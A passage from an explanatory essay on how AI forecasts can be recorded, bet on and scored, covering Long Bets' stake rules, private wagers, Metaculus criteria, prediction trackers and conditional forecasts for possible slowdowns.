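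Long Bets, a public register of wagers, does better at recording reasons. Business Insider reports that anyone publishing a prediction there must write an argument for it, pay $50 and look at least two years ahead. Kevin Kelly, who founded Long Bets with Stewart Brand in 2002, wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that it was meant to encourage responsibility by keeping a public list of predictions. The non-profit Long Now Foundation runs it and judges the outcomes.

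The stakes limit what Long Bets can measure. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* explains that both sides put up the same amount, at least $200 each, and that the winner's chosen charity receives both stakes and half of the investment income. Equal stakes attract people who think they will probably win, so the forecaster who gave AGI a 30% chance by 2026 would have had no reason to bet on it. Because half of the income is lost, bettors need to be even more confident. If investments grow by 7% a year, the winning charity will receive about $593 from a ten-year bet with $200 stakes, while $200 in an ordinary charitable fund would have grown to $393. A bettor who cares only about their own charity therefore needs to be at least 66% confident.

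A commenter writing on behalf of Long Bets replied on the same post that this calculation ignores the value of a clear record and a judge who will outlive the bettors. The register's longest bet at the time ran from 2002 to 2150. Such a record and judge are an advantage for distant forecasts, but few people have used Long Bets. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says that the register "never really caught on", partly because its website barely worked for several years.

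The advantage of a private bet over all these systems is that the opponent has a reason to read the terms closely. In 1995 Kelly bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 about whether civilisation would be collapsing by 2020. They had to define collapse, and settled on a global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and environmental disasters that made whole continents unlivable. In *A Brief History of Betting on the Future*, Kelly recalled that the bet forced both men to refine strongly held beliefs.

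Private bets are also easy to arrange. *Long Term Bets* recommends confirming the terms by email if the two people trust each other. Most losers of the Levy bet paid promptly, but one did not, and nobody could make him. Losers who pay do not always concede the argument. The fund manager Ted Seides bet Warren Buffett that hedge funds would beat the American stock market over ten years. He conceded the bet in 2017 but attributed his loss to the market's unexpectedly strong performance, although that performance was about average by historical standards.

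### Can precise criteria miss what matters?

The more precisely a forecaster defines a milestone, the more likely events are to make the definition look irrelevant. In *10 outlandish future predictions* (2014), Rose of the Long Now Foundation said of the foundation's bets that often "what was being argued about was not even relevant".

The Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI may be an example. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set four tests, one of which is an old Atari game. According to *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had reportedly passed the other three. Few people in 2026 would measure AI's importance by its skill at Atari. But the written criteria are still useful, because without them it would be easy to miss that Mollick credited the three passes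 to three different models, whereas the question requires a single system to pass every test.

Forecasters can reduce the risk of relying on a misleading milestone by choosing several that are unlikely to mislead in the same way, such as a test score, a measure of employment and a panel's verdict. They can also state in advance what each is meant to indicate. If a measure turns out to be a poor guide, they should keep the grade, explain what went wrong and choose a better measure for the next forecast. Even a question that turns out to be irrelevant is less misleading than one so vague that no answer to it can be shown to be wrong.

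### Who escapes scoring?

Scoring is unfair because it can embarrass only people who make forecasts. Rodney Brooks invites criticism every January by publishing his scorecard, a risk that sceptics who made no dated predictions don't face. Redwood Research expected Anthropic's prediction to fail but thought the company deserved some credit for making it. That seems right, provided the credit is for being open to checking and doesn't make the scoring more lenient.

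Outsiders can track the predictions of people who never volunteered to be tracked. Metaculus has pages that collect dated predictions by public figures and link them to related questions. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* proposes a site that would gather forecasts from interviews, posts and podcasts. One small existing attempt, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had logged 11 forecasts by September and settled five, one of which had come true.

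That 20% is almost no evidence about forecasters in general, because the site logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions. All five settled forecasts were that AI would do something soon. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. Superforecasters had thought this very unlikely, but the ledger's settled list omits their mistake. A fair tracker would start from the event and list what everybody had said about it, including people who had called it unlikely.

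Nobody can score people who made no forecast, but readers don't have to treat an empty record as a good one. The judge could reasonably ask a critic who calls a forecast absurd for a number on the same question, then compare the two scores.

### Bets that nobody could collect

Bets are a poor test of beliefs about extreme outcomes. A person who expects AGI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, gains nothing by winning $10,000 when it arrives. In the comments on a forum post about the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one person offered to bet up to that amount against short timelines, but admitted that the offer did not work for people who were certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI.

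The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives a believer $1,000 at the start of 2027, and the believer must pay back $2,000 at the end of 2030 if AGI has not arrived. Ignoring interest, this is attractive to a believer who puts the chance of having to repay below 50%. But the believer could instead borrow $1,000 from a bank at 7% a year and owe about $1,311 after four years. Neither debt matters if the world ends first, and the bank loan is cheaper if life carries on as usual. A believer may therefore refuse the bet just because the bank offers better terms. The sceptic also has to trust that the believer will be able to repay in 2030. Keeping the money in a shared account would stop the believer from spending it before then, which is the reason for paying first.

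Opponents can avoid the problem by betting on earlier milestones, such as the checkpoints that Redwood Research worked out for Anthropic's forecast. If both have published probabilities, they can compare Brier scores instead of betting money.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A warning may prevent what it predicts. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues urged companies to pause or slow down, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. If that happened, a missed date would be partly a sign of success. A forecast can also make the event come sooner, for instance by persuading a rival company to speed up.

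Metaculus's conditional pairs help with this. Forecasters give one probability that applies if some other event happens and another that applies if it doesn't. Metaculus later annuls the forecast whose condition wasn't met and scores the other. The forecaster in the earlier example gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 20% with one. If governments slow AI down and AGI does not arrive by then, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04, and the forecaster can't take credit for the 60% forecast.

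The pair works only if "slowdown" has its own criteria. If a slowdown does occur, the pair can't show whether the 60% was right, so a group whose warning had averted AGI in 2028 would look the same as one that had raised a false alarm. The best remaining evidence would be how well the group had forecast milestones that came before the slowdown.
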